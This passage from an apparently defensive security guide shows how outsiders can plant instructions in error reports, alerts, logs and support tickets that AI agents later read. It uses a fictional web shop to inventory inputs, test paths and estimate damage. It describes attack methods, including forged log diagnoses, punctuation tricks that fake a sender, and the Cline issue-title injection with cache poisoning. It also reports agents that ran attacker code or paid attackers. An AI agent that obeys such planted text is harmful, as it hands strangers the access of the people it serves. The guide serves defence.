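Shared vendor accounts are the hardest to handle. A web agency may keep all its clients' projects in a single account, so each client publishes a key that it can't see, limit or revoke. The inventory should name a contact at the agency and a deputy at the client. A contractor who sets up the client's alerting may also keep a working key long after the contract ends.

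### The six inputs of an example company

The web shop from the earlier examples is called Larkfield here and has a full set of inputs. Larkfield and its settings are fictional. Its retention periods and size limits are those it has chosen or bought, rather than the vendors' defaults.

| Input | Owner | Who can write | Identity check | Free text | Length limit | Retention | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
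| A. Storefront DSN (Sentry) | Lead web developer | Anyone who opens the shop | None | Almost every field | Not yet known | 90 days | New issues to Slack; some to Jira by hand |
| B. Browser-monitoring token (Datadog) | Lead web developer | Anyone who opens the shop | None | Error messages, page addresses, custom attributes | Not yet known | 30 days | Weekly error report by e-mail |
| C. PagerDuty integration key in a public repository | None found; head of operations takes over | Anyone who reads the repository | Possession of the key | Alert title, affected system, custom details, links | 1,024 characters for the title; the rest not yet known | No end date | Slack incident channel |
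| D. Self-registration portal (Jira Service Management) | Support manager | Anyone with an e-mail address | Confirmation link | Customer's name, subject, description, comments, attachments | 20 MB per attachment; text not yet known | Three years | Links from developers' issues in Jira |
| E. Support mailbox (Zendesk) | Support manager | Anyone who can send e-mail | None | Sender's name, subject, body, attachments | 25 MB per message | Three years | Jira, without the original sender |
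| F. Web server logs | Head of operations | Anyone who requests a page | None | Requested path, User-Agent, referring page, user names from failed logins | 8 KB per header | 30 days | Datadog; a one-year archive in cloud storage |

Larkfield's team found A and B by watching the checkout page. Sentry's administration page listed three keys for the storefront project. One was in the checkout page and another was in an old version of the mobile app. The third had a generated name, and nobody knew where it was used. All three write to the same project, so the inventory has one entry for them, with a note to find out who uses the third.

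The PagerDuty key was in the setup guide of a small deployment tool that a former engineer had published two years earlier. GitHub's scanner had reported nothing, as expected from the table of patterns. The team found the key by searching for its exact value.

A tester with a private e-mail address had an account on the portal within two minutes, although the support manager had described it as a service for trade customers and its welcome page says the same.

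Some entries are marked "not yet known", which is better than a guess. The team can fill in most of them during the marker test by submitting a long, harmless string and checking where it is cut off.

### Which inputs to examine first

Six entries need little sorting, but a large company might have several hundred. Three properties give a workable order.

Fields that accept free text matter most. If the server accepts only a star rating or a choice from a menu, an outsider cannot enter an instruction or a false explanation. The team can move such a field to the bottom of the list once it has confirmed that the server enforces this limit.

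The next factor in the ranking is whether the writer is anonymous, because blocking an anonymous sender does little to stop the next attempt. Registration helps only if getting an account takes some effort. A portal that sends a confirmation link to any address should rank just below an anonymous form, while one that admits only approved customers can rank much lower. However, a stranger who takes over a customer's account gets that customer's access.

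Whether an input is public by design or exposed by a leak affects the response it needs more than the danger it poses. A published key needs careful tracing, because replacing it won't keep outsiders out. The company should replace a leaked key the same day, because staff expect only their own monitoring tools to write to that input and will be less suspicious of a forged alert than of an e-mail from a stranger.

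Larkfield therefore takes C out of the queue and replaces the key at once. It keeps the entry, because forged alerts could already be in the incident history. The others come in this order:

1. E, the support mailbox. It is anonymous, it takes long text and attachments, and its copies in Jira lose the sender.
2. A, the storefront DSN. It is just as anonymous and gives the sender nearly every field, but its main copy stays in a project that everyone knows holds crash reports.
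3. D, the portal. It takes much the same text as the mailbox, from people who have confirmed an address.
4. B, the browser-monitoring token. It has fewer free fields than the DSN, and its only copy is a weekly report.
5. F, the web server logs. The fields are short, and the encoding of web addresses can garble what a visitor puts in them.

The ranking could change once the team knows who reads each input, and low-ranked entries still need tracing. The log attack by Pasquini and colleagues usually worked even when the logs held only encoded web addresses.

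## Tracing which agents read those places, and testing the path

Larkfield ranked its six inputs by who can write to them, without considering who reads them. A mailbox that only people read is less urgent than a log that feeds an agent, so the team now has to find every agent that can read Sentry, Datadog, PagerDuty, Jira or Zendesk, including any that nobody at the company decided to install. The team then submits something from outside and checks where it appears.

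### Readers that come with the product

The vendors' own AI features are the easiest readers to find because they have a settings page, though they are easy to forget because nobody had to switch them on. For example, blocking Atlassian's Rovo in one app doesn't necessarily keep it away from that app's data. *Manage Rovo access* warns that if any app on a site has AI active, the AI features can use data from all the apps there. Larkfield should list Rovo as a possible reader of its portal even if someone has blocked it for the service desk.

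When a chat assistant can search, it picks which records to read, so an employee who asks about refunds may get an answer based on a stranger's ticket that the employee never opened. For these assistants, the team should record everything the search covers, not only what people usually ask about.

Sentry's Seer can start without anyone asking it to. Sentry's *Autofix* gives three conditions for an automatic run in a project with automation switched on: the issue has at least ten events, it occurred in the last 14 days, and a model rates it as reasonably fixable. An outsider with the DSN can meet the first two by sending the same report ten times, and can probably influence the rating as well, since the report is presumably part of what the model rates. Depending on the project's settings, Seer stops after naming a cause, planning a fix or drafting a code change. It can also hand its plan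 to a coding agent from Anthropic, Cursor or GitHub. That agent needs its own entry, because the outsider's text reaches it through Seer's conclusions.

Sentry has one setting that turns off generative AI features for the whole organisation and another that only stops Seer from writing code. Sentry notes that the second setting doesn't affect a team's own coding agents.

### Agents that run without anyone asking

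Employees can also set up agents that start automatically. Cursor's *Automations* describes cloud agents that run on a schedule or in response to events in other systems, such as a new Sentry issue or PagerDuty incident. Cursor's *Investigate Sentry issues* is a ready-made version that reads each new issue, inspects the source code and posts a comment or proposes a code change. Such an agent can read a stranger's crash report before a developer gets to it in the queue.

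Cursor's automations don't start when someone proposes a code change from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), because running outsiders' code with the repository's permissions isn't safe. Cursor doesn't describe a similar rule for Sentry issues, although outsiders can write those too.

Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code can also start when a monitoring tool sends them an alert. Anthropic labels the alert's text as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the task's saved prompt says to. This is a sensible default, but the label covers only the text that arrives with the trigger. If the task then fetches the full error report through a connector, that report doesn't carry the label. A new task also includes all its owner's connectors unless the owner removes some, so a task for sorting alerts may be able to post in Slack or edit tickets.

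These tasks act under their owner's name in other systems, so regular activity at three in the morning from a developer who works days is a useful clue that one is running.

Sometimes a small program sits between the monitoring tool and the agent. Microsoft's *HTTP Triggers* explains that Datadog, Dynatrace, Jira and Splunk can't sign in to its Azure SRE Agent directly, so customers use a cloud function to receive and forward each message. A team checking Datadog would find a webhook that leads to a function, with no mention of an agent, and would have to open the function to see where the message goes next.

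### What the records show

Connectors on laptops leave the least evidence. A developer who uses Sentry's hosted connector approves it through an OAuth consent screen, which creates an authorisation grant that an administrator may be able to look up. When Cursor asks for access, for example, Sentry has the user choose permissions such as inspecting or triaging issues. A connector that runs locally uses a personal Sentry token instead. Its requests probably look like those of any other script the developer runs.

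The team can search the laptops directly. Snyk's *Agent Scan* automatically finds the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Windsurf. Device-management software can run such a scanner on every company laptop.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's AI settings | Built-in features and how far they may go | Agents from other companies |
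| Authorisation grants | The app and its permissions | Personal tokens |
| Atlassian's log of connector use | Tool, action and user for each call | The person behind a shared token |
| Cursor's team audit log (Enterprise plan) | Changes to shared automations | Private automations |
| Scan of company laptops | Connectors in known configuration files | Private computers, cloud agents, unfamiliar products |

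Atlassian's records have two gaps. If the customer pays for the Guard Standard security plan, Atlassian logs the first time someone authorises its connector through OAuth, but not later authorisations by other users, so one entry could represent any number of users. The log of individual tool calls is better, and every customer gets it, but when an agent signs in with an API token that belongs to a shared account, the log names only that account.

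Service desks are especially likely to have the second gap, because Atlassian offers its Jira Service Management tools only to agents that use an API token. Microsoft also recommends a token for connecting its incident agent to Atlassian, which avoids a browser sign-in. Atlassian lets administrators restrict which AI products may connect, but this restriction applies only to OAuth connections. Agents that use a token bypass it, though restrictions on network addresses still apply.

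Some agents that read these places will leave no record that the company can inspect. A developer may have set up a connector on a private computer, or in a virtual machine that the scanner doesn't search. Larkfield's scan found coding agents on 37 laptops, and the team learned of three more by asking. People answer more honestly if the team promises not to punish anyone for a connector it didn't know about.

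A log of tool calls also can't show why an agent did something. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 simulated agent tasks and planted faults in half of them, including injected instructions. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records in OpenTelemetry, a common format for tracing software, revealed 23.3% but also raised false alarms on 35% of the clean runs. Shah and Kathrotia's own records, which note where each piece of text came from, revealed 98.3%. They designed both the faults and the method that found the most, so the gap may be much smaller on other systems. But neither the tool-call log nor the OpenTelemetry records show whether a text came from a trusted source, which an investigator would need to know here.

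### Four facts about each reader

For each agent, the team writes down what starts it, whose permissions it uses, which fields it receives and which other tools it has in the same session. Larkfield's three agents look like this:

| | Coding agents on 40 laptops | Incident agent | Service-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A developer's request | Every new alert | An hourly schedule |
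| Permissions | The developer's own | A service account's | The support manager's |
| Outsiders' text it receives | Sentry reports; portal tickets linked from developers' issues | Alert text; browser errors and server logs in Datadog | Portal tickets; copies of support e-mails in Jira |
| Tools in the same session | Source code, terminal, web access | Datadog searches, PagerDuty actions, Slack | Ticket search, labels, replies to customers |

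The last row is the hardest to fill in because a connector often brings more tools than its owner wanted. Cursor gives an automation every tool that a connected server offers. It also adds the tools that all its cloud agents have, and these tools don't appear on the list of connectors.

The team should also record whether the agent keeps a memory between runs. Cursor's automations do so by default, and Cursor warns that untrusted input can lead to misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs.

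### How harmless tools combine

Access reviewers usually look at one connector at a time. At Larkfield, they would approve the Sentry connector, which fetches error reports, and the developers' GitHub connector, which can publish code, because each does what its owner wants. But when an agent has both in the same session, a stranger's error report can influence the code that the agent publishes.

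Invariant Labs, a research company that Snyk bought in 2025, calls this a toxic flow, in which tools that are "benign individually" become harmful when an attacker can combine them. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* adds that access reviews confirm each tool's purpose but rarely check whether outside text could trigger a chain of tools.

Toxic flow analysis searches for such chains. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), it first graphs all the orders in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far to trust what it returns, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break security if the agent carried them out. The analysis can also use recordings of agents at work.

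To identify data-leak risks, Snyk Labs looks for a tool that brings in untrusted content, a tool that can access private data and a public sink tool, which can send information to the attacker. This applies the lethal trifecta to individual tools. Snyk also labels destructive tools, which matter when an agent can close alerts or delete files.

A team with three agents can do this on paper by listing each agent's tools, marking those that return text from inputs in the inventory, and drawing arrows from them to the tools that can do harm. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks calls the method "a primary technique" for examining agents, but places it under "Assess", its category for things worth exploring.

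The result depends on the labels. A scanner can recognise a Jira connector, but it can't easily detect that this company's Jira contains e-mails from strangers, so the team has to correct the label from its own inventory. The method is also of little use for an agent with a terminal. A terminal can read files, send data and run programs, so almost any outside text completes a toxic flow. The method is more useful for agents like the service-desk assistant, whose tools seem limited.

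A toxic flow can occur within a single connector, as in the Supabase attack. The team should examine individual tools even when they all come from one connector.

### Seven live pairs out of eighteen

Larkfield now puts its six inputs and three agents in one table. An input and an agent form a live pair if text from the input can reach the agent during the agent's normal work.

| Input | Coding agents on 40 laptops | Incident agent | Service-desk assistant |
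|---|---|---|---|
| A. Storefront DSN | Live | – | – |
| B. Browser-monitoring token | – | Live | – |
| C. PagerDuty integration key | – | Live | – |
| D. Self-registration portal | Live | – | Live |
| E. Support mailbox | – | – | Live |
| F. Web server logs | – | Live | – |

Seven of the 18 pairs are live, and every input has at least one agent reading it.

C stays live although Larkfield has replaced the leaked key, because the incident agent also looks up past incidents.

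The entry for the coding agents and E is blank only because developers can't open the Jira project that receives Zendesk's copies. If an administrator gives developers access, this becomes the eighth live pair without any change to an agent.

The table also changes the order of work. F came last among the inputs, but the team tests it first because the incident agent starts whenever an alert fires and reads those logs. Someone with no key or account might be able to set off an alert and plant a false explanation for it, as in the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues.

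Each "Live" for the coding agents stands for 40 laptops, so two inputs on each laptop, plus the other five pairs, make 85 combinations. Larkfield needn't test all of them, but it should test every distinct set-up, with a separate test for a laptop whose agent runs commands without asking.

### The marker test

The marker test checks the table by tracing a harmless string from each input to the agents. A separate trial then shows whether an agent follows a harmless request.

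The team first gets written permission from everyone who owns a system the text will pass through. At Larkfield, that means the lead web developer, the head of operations, the support manager and any outside agency whose account the test touches. The permission lists the inputs, the dates and the person who can stop the test. The team should also check each vendor's rules on security testing. Tenet's field test is a poor model for this step.

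Next the team sets up a test project in Sentry, a PagerDuty service that alerts only the testers, and a test queue in the service desk. Each needs the same filters, forwarding rules and connectors as the real one. Web server logs are harder to separate, so Larkfield uses a staging server that sends its logs to a test account.

The test string contains no instruction. It can be a made-up word followed by random letters, and the tester uses a different string for each input and field to tell which ones got through. If the inventory doesn't list a length limit, the tester can find it by repeating the string and numbering each copy. The last number that arrives shows roughly where the system cut the text.

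The tester submits the strings from outside the company network, without an employee's login, and gives the agents time to run. Seer waits for ten events, so one report won't trigger it. However, Sentry may group repeated reports into an existing issue. An agent that starts only on new issues would then ignore them, and the tester may wrongly conclude that no agent reads the reports.

To find out which agents received a string, the tester reads what the tools returned to each agent, because an agent can read a string without mentioning it in its answer. Claude Code's scheduled tasks keep each run as a session that the owner can open. For the laptops, a developer makes an ordinary request, such as a summary of open errors, and the tester inspects the session afterwards. The tester should also check the agents' memories and the copies that the inventory lists. Searching for a string can write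 it into another log, so it helps to note the time of each search.

If the string arrived, the team moves to an isolated session. The session has the same model, standing instructions and approval settings as the real agent, but it contains invented data and no working credentials. It can't reach the company's systems or the internet. Simulated tools replace the real ones and record what the agent tries to do.

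The record now contains a harmless request, such as adding a made-up word to the summary or creating an empty file in a temporary folder. The request should fit the agent's job. Pasquini and colleagues found that blunt orders failed where instructions presented as plausible repairs worked, so testing only blunt orders would make the agent look safer than it is.

For each run, the tester notes whether the agent read the record and, if it did, whether it ignored the request, proposed the action and waited for approval, or carried out the action. Only runs in which the agent read the record count towards the success rate.

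A harmless request tests only whether a stranger's text can change what the agent does. An agent that adds a word to a summary might still refuse to run an unknown program. But if the request works, that is enough reason to look at what else the agent can do.

Afterwards the team deletes the test records, their copies and anything the agents remembered.

### How many runs are enough

Language models don't always respond the same way to the same text, so one run shows little. Suppose the agent follows the request with probability *p* each time and the runs are independent. The chance that it never does so in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with no successes, at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

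*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 runs, the limit is about 14%. If the agent obeyed 14% of the time, about one in 20 such 20-run tests would still show only failures. For 300 runs, the limit is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

An upper limit of 14% is not very comforting, because at that rate an attacker who also made 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Even at 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

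Each run should start in a fresh session with an empty memory, or one run may affect the next. The runs should also use several wordings, because an attacker will use whichever works best. If a team tries 30 wordings ten times each and all 300 runs fail, the 1% limit applies to the average across those wordings. For any single wording, ten failures only rule out success rates above about 26%. Testing more wordings is therefore more useful than repeating the same one another hundred times.

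A single success settles whether the path exists. More runs would only measure how often it works.

### Results that reassure too easily

- The test covered only one of the model versions that employees use.
- The test used one wording, or only orders that no real record would contain.
- The marker never appeared in the agent's answer, but nobody checked what the agent had read.
- The tester rejected every proposed command. A tester who expects an attack is more careful than an engineer at night, and some agents don't ask at all.
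- The agent ignored text in the alert that started it, but nobody tested the reports and logs it fetched afterwards.
- An administrator had blocked an AI product's domain in Atlassian, but the agent connected with an API token.
- The test ended before the agent's next scheduled run, or before Seer had received enough events to start.

Larkfield repeats the test whenever a model, a connector or an agent's standing instructions change. It also runs the marker part every month, because a new forwarding rule can connect a surface to an agent where the table had a blank, even if nobody has changed the agent.

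## Estimating the blast radius

Larkfield's table has seven live pairs, and the team can't deal with them all in the same week. To decide where to start, it estimates what a forged record could do through each pair. That depends on how many agent sessions will read the record, how likely a session is to follow the record's instructions, and what a session that follows them can reach. A single risk score would be quick but would conflate these three factors.

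The team can count sessions from logs or by asking people how they work, and it can roughly measure obedience in the isolated trials. It can work out reach from tools and permissions without running a model.

### How many sessions read the record

Suppose an outsider sends a forged crash report to Larkfield's storefront project. Forty developers have the Sentry connector, and on a normal working day a tenth of them, or four, each ask an agent to clear the queue. If someone closes the issue after five working days, agents will have read the report in 20 sessions.

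The five days are the least certain part of the estimate. Larkfield keeps reports for 90 days, and if nobody closes this one, about 256 sessions will read it over 64 working days. The number could also be much lower than 20. An agent may stop after ten issues and never reach the forged one. An outsider can make that less likely by sending the report repeatedly, which moves it up a list sorted by frequency. An agent may also recognise the trick on the first morning and warn a developer, who deletes the report.

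Deleting injected text doesn't help if an agent has already stored it. In one experiment cited by Shah and Kathrotia, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory and recalled them later on other websites. If an agent keeps a memory, the team should include its later sessions in the blast radius.

For Larkfield's other agents, one forged record may reach only one session, because each new alert starts the incident agent and the service-desk assistant probably reads a new ticket once, on its next hourly run. But the outsider can send another record whenever they like.

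### The chance that at least one obeys

If each session obeys with probability *p*, and the sessions are independent, the formula used for the test runs also gives the chance that at least one of the 20 obeys:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

| Chance that one session obeys | At least one of 20 | At least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 18% | 92% |
| 10% | 88% | Practically 100% |

A clean test result doesn't put Larkfield in the top row. Even 300 trials without a success only rule out success rates above about 1%, and at a 1% rate the chance of a success within the week is still 18%.

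Developers' experience can't replace trials, because a developer who gets a good bug fix has little reason to suspect that the agent did anything else. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of office tasks in which agents often delivered correct work but also did something nobody had authorised.

The trials also have to include attacks that give the agent false facts, as well as disguised orders. Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft described such attacks in July 2026. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) explains that agents use punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets to separate a trusted field, like the sender's name, from untrusted text, like the body of a message. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by strict rules, but a model infers what it means. If an attacker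 puts similar characters into the message body, the model may treat part of it as a second message from a different sender. The characters don't have to match the real punctuation, and in some tests a dollar sign was enough.

The researchers used this to make a stranger's GitHub comment look like a project maintainer's. When a developer told a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent proposed the stranger's command, which ran if the developer approved it. Defences that look for disguised instructions tend to miss this, as they missed most of the forged diagnoses in logs. An agent that ignored 300 disguised instructions might still accept a false author name, so the team needs a separate rate for each kind of text.

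Approval prompts reduce the rate less than one might expect. According to The Hacker News, the browser agent Claude in Chrome asks before it clicks, but the prompt doesn't show which element it will click or why. Coding agents give their reasons, but in these attacks the reasons rest on forged facts. The team should count a session as obedient if the agent proposes the action and a busy developer would plausibly approve it.

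### Why the sessions are not independent

The formula treats the 20 sessions as independent. This is doubtful when most of Larkfield's developers use the same coding agent, with the same model, to read the same text. The sessions do differ in the developer's request, the other issues in the queue and the randomness in the model's output. But a text's success or failure in one session will probably be repeated in others.

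The table shows three situations in which a session obeys 10% of the time on average.

| How the 10% comes about | At least one of 20 obeys | Obedient sessions when that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every session has its own 10% chance | 88% | About 2 |
| One text in five works, and then half the time | 20% | About 10 |
| One text in ten works, and then every time | 10% | 20 |

Assuming that the sessions are independent probably overstates the chance that a single forged report succeeds, but it also understates how many laptops a successful one affects. If Larkfield finds one laptop on which the agent obeyed the report, it should assume there are others and check all 20 sessions.

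A test by the security company Zscaler suggests that whether an agent follows hidden instructions depends heavily on its model. Zscaler found a website with hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a small fee in cryptocurrency. It then gave a test agent web browsing and payment tools and tried the page with 26 models. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models tested, but a company that uses only one of those four would be badly mistaken to assume a 15% chance of payment per session.

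The lower figures in the table offer Larkfield little reassurance, because a competent attacker can subscribe to the same coding agent, test different wordings and send only one that works, rather than a text chosen at random. If that text also works half the time at Larkfield, at least one success in 20 sessions is almost certain. The attacker can't copy Larkfield's standing instructions or approval settings, so their test results may not hold there. But they can also send several reports. If each of ten different texts has a one-in-five chance of being one that works, the chance that at least one works is 89%.

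For planning, 88% is therefore a reasonable figure for a patient attacker, even though the calculation behind it is wrong for a single text.

### One text sent to many companies

The attacker reaches all 20 of Larkfield's sessions with one web request, and can send the same text to other companies with one more request each. They could send it to the 2,388 organisations that Tenet counted. If one in a hundred has an agent that reads the text, and a tenth of those agents follow its instructions, the attacker gets into about two companies.

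Here too, the result depends on how similar the agents are. If the 24 or so companies with an agent all use the same product, the text may work at nearly all of them or at none.

Attackers can reuse a text more easily when many companies run the same monitoring product. According to figures from Tenet in Infosecurity Magazine, 48% of Fortune 500 companies run Datadog, and four million developers use Sentry. The figures don't measure how many of these users have a complete path, but an attacker who has learned how one product passes text to an agent can try the same approach on many other organizations that use it. Larkfield can't assume it is too small to be attacked, because an attacker doesn't have to single it out.

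### How far an obedient session reaches

The team starts with the session's own tools, then traces the credentials on the machine, the systems those credentials open, and the people or products that depend on those systems. It follows each path until the attacker would need something they can't get, such as approval from a colleague who reads requests carefully before agreeing to them.

An agent's tools can already reach a lot on a developer's laptop. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a terminal automatically runs certain files when it opens. If the agent can write to one of them, the attacker's code can run again after the session ends.

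The credentials usually include the cloud keys and Git logins that Tenet found within reach. NVIDIA adds keys that give access to other machines and settings files in project folders, which often contain tokens. The team should list these credentials by checking a few real laptops rather than asking developers, because people forget tokens they created for short tasks. For each credential, the team should record which account it belongs to, whether it can write as well as read, and when it expires.

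An agent's credentials often open systems that nobody expected them to. A token meant for one test project may work for the whole cloud account. The agent can also reach internal services that require no credential because they accept any request from the company network. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* warns that known but neglected flaws in such systems become reachable through an agent. In its demonstration, an attack replaced every e-mail address in a customer table with a version encrypted under the attacker's key, which shows that a company can lose data without the data leaving its systems.

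The harm can spread to Larkfield's other developers and its customers. In NVIDIA's example, an agent adds a harmful hook to a code repository. A hook is a command that a coding agent runs automatically at certain moments. Everyone who copies the repository also gets the hook. If the altered code reaches the shop's checkout page, customers receive it too.

The head of operations wants Larkfield's incident agent to restart services and undo deployments as well as investigate alerts, so the team estimates what the agent could reach with those rights before anyone grants them.

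| | Coding agent on a laptop | Incident agent with production rights | Service-desk assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session's tools | Source code, terminal, web access | Logs, alerts, Slack, restarts, rollbacks | Ticket search, labels, replies |
| Credentials within reach | Whatever the developer has stored | Its service account's, and any secrets in the logs | Passwords that people have pasted into tickets |
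| Systems they open | Repositories, cloud accounts, internal services | Every service the account may change | The ticket system; others only if an outsider obtains a password that still works |
| People and products downstream | Colleagues who copy the code, the shop's customers | Customers during an outage | Customers whose tickets it can read or answer |
| Who might stop it | The developer, if the agent asks | Possibly nobody at night | Nobody, if replies go out automatically |

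The laptop gives an attacker the widest reach, but getting from there to customers takes several steps. With production rights, the incident agent can affect customers in one step, such as rolling a service back to an older, vulnerable version.

The service-desk assistant can only search and reply, but it searches three years of tickets with the support manager's permissions and can send what it finds to the person who asked. It could also send a customer a false payment address in Larkfield's name. It can't install anything or take down the shop, which limits the damage.

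An agent's reach also includes the agents that read its output. If a coding agent on a laptop reads the Slack channel where the incident agent posts its diagnosis, a forged log line can reach that laptop. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which faults spread further as the chain of agents grew longer.

Ranking the pairs by the chance of success multiplied by the damage works badly when the chance is uncertain by a factor of ten and the damage ranges from a mislabelled ticket to the loss of the shop's cloud account. Larkfield therefore keeps the three answers separate. Where a session can reach something the company couldn't recover from, a low estimate of obedience doesn't move that pair down the list.

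### Cline's issue sorter

In February 2026, the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, discovered that an apparently modest agent could reach further than it seemed. On 21 December 2025 they had set up a GitHub job in which Claude sorted new issues. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and Claude would analyse it with the ability to run shell commands. Because the issue's title became part of Claude's prompt, an outsider could write a title that told Claude to install a helper package first, which would run the outsider's code.

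The job's own permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. It ran on a temporary machine, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's service.

However, the sorting job shared a cache with Cline's nightly release. A cache stores files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Code running in the sorting job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then store altered ones under the names the nightly release expected. The nightly release would load those files while it held the keys for publishing Cline, so a check of the sorting job alone would have missed those keys. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that the keys could also publish ordinary releases.

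Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page where Cline checked its work showed no active tokens. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan they held valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

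Someone used the remaining token on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists one change, a script that also installed OpenClaw, which is a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of installations is unknown and may be lower, since scanners and mirrors also download packages. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives Cline around 90,000 downloads in a week. If spread evenly, that is about 4,300 every eight hours, so the 4,000 could be ordinary traffic. But some downloads did lead to installations. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick"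 in OpenClaw installations that day.

Security companies disagreed about how serious this release was. Likhith, of StepSecurity, describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold with access to the terminal and the whole disk. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considers the impact low because the script neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service. Plate's reason removes most of Likhith's concern about this release, but whoever had the token could have published something much worse.

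The release, the stolen token and the changed file are well established. Khan also showed that the entry point could be exploited. Claude ran his test code in every attempt on a copy of the repository, as we would expect if sessions that read the same text tend to behave alike.

There is less evidence that the attacker got the token through the sorting job. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do but includes no log of Claude obeying an attacker. Khan found nightly releases that had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of his own cache-poisoning tool, but says it is unclear whether the attacker got in through the sorting job. Zenity's Michael Bargury later recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. He reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) that an unknown account opened the issue on 28 January with a title copied from tests Khan had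 run in a public repository. Bargury attributes the February release to the same account with "high confidence" and suspects a bug hunter rather than a criminal.

The attacker probably got in through the sorting job, since the dates fit and none of these accounts gives another explanation. This is still an inference, and the AI Incident Database sensibly says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the job.

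### Demonstrated and observed harm

Khan points out that Cline had celebrated five million installs, and that a malicious update could have reached developers who had automatic updates on. The actual attack put an unwanted but harmless program in a package with about 4,000 downloads. Cline had replaced the keys for its editor extension, so the attacker couldn't use the old ones.

An estimate of reach describes possible harm. Demonstrated harm is what researchers have caused in a test, and observed harm is what an attacker has done to someone. The unauthorised Cline release is observed harm, even if the first link in the attack chain is inferred. The service-desk attacks and Tenet's field test are demonstrations, though the field test is unusually strong because the package ran at real organisations.

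There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming a company by sending its agents a forged error report, alert, log line or service-desk ticket. The closest case is the Cline attack, if the inference that the attacker used a public issue tracker is right.

Attackers are trying similar methods elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint that found instructions for AI agents hidden in web pages. Some were pranks, while others were meant to make agents steal keys, delete files or move money. Google counted 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. StepSecurity also describes a bot, itself run by AI, that tried to trick an AI reviewer into adding harmful code to a project.

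The cryptocurrency wallet behind the page Zscaler tested had received some payments, but according to SC Media none matched the amount the page requested, so the attempt alone doesn't prove a loss.

The lack of confirmed cases through telemetry or tickets is only weak reassurance. The Cline release was discovered because anyone could inspect the package, whereas a key stolen from a laptop leaves no public trace. The victim might find the stolen key in use months later and never connect it to a crash report. Still, a large and destructive campaign would probably have become known, so these attacks are unlikely to be widespread already.

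Larkfield's team has no data on how often a forged record will arrive, so it assumes one has arrived and ranks the agents by what would follow. The coding agents come first because of their reach and the number of sessions. The service-desk assistant is second because it can send customers' data out in a reply. The incident agent is third for now, but it would move to the top if the head of operations gave it production rights.

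## Choosing and checking the controls

Larkfield's team knows which agents to protect first, but not yet where to put the controls. A forged record passes through an input, a connector and an agent's session before it does any harm, and the team can put a control at each point. The earlier controls tend to be easy to add but let some forged records through. Limits on what the agent can do inconvenience developers and support staff more, but they still work after a forged record has misled the model.

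### At the input

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a leaked key | New records from anyone who has the old key | Lost alerts, if a forgotten tool still uses the old key | The same leak exposes the new key |
| Approve portal accounts by hand | Tickets from strangers | Staff time, and new customers wait for help | An outsider takes over a customer's account |
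| Relay browser events through one's own server | Reports sent straight to the monitoring service | A server to run, and lost reports when it is down | The relay forwards forged reports with the real ones |
| Filter known attack text | Copies of a published attack, as with Sentry's filter for Tenet's test string | Upkeep, and some lost genuine reports | The attacker rewords the text |
| Limit how much each sender can submit | Floods, and attacks that need many records | Lost reports when a bad release crashes the page for everyone | One record may be enough |

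Many monitoring services also let a customer list the websites allowed to send events. When a page sends an event, the browser adds an Origin header that names the page's site, and the service rejects the event if that site isn't on the list. This stops another website from using Larkfield's key in its own visitors' browsers. Browsers don't let a page change the header, but an outsider can write a small program that sends events with Larkfield's address in it, so the setting doesn't verify who sent an event.

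A relay is a server the company runs that receives events from customers' browsers and passes them to the monitoring service, so the DSN no longer appears in the page. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentjacking*, a guide to hardening OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recommends using a relay and replacing any DSN found in public code. Replacing the DSN helps only once the relay is running, because otherwise the new DSN would appear in the page too.

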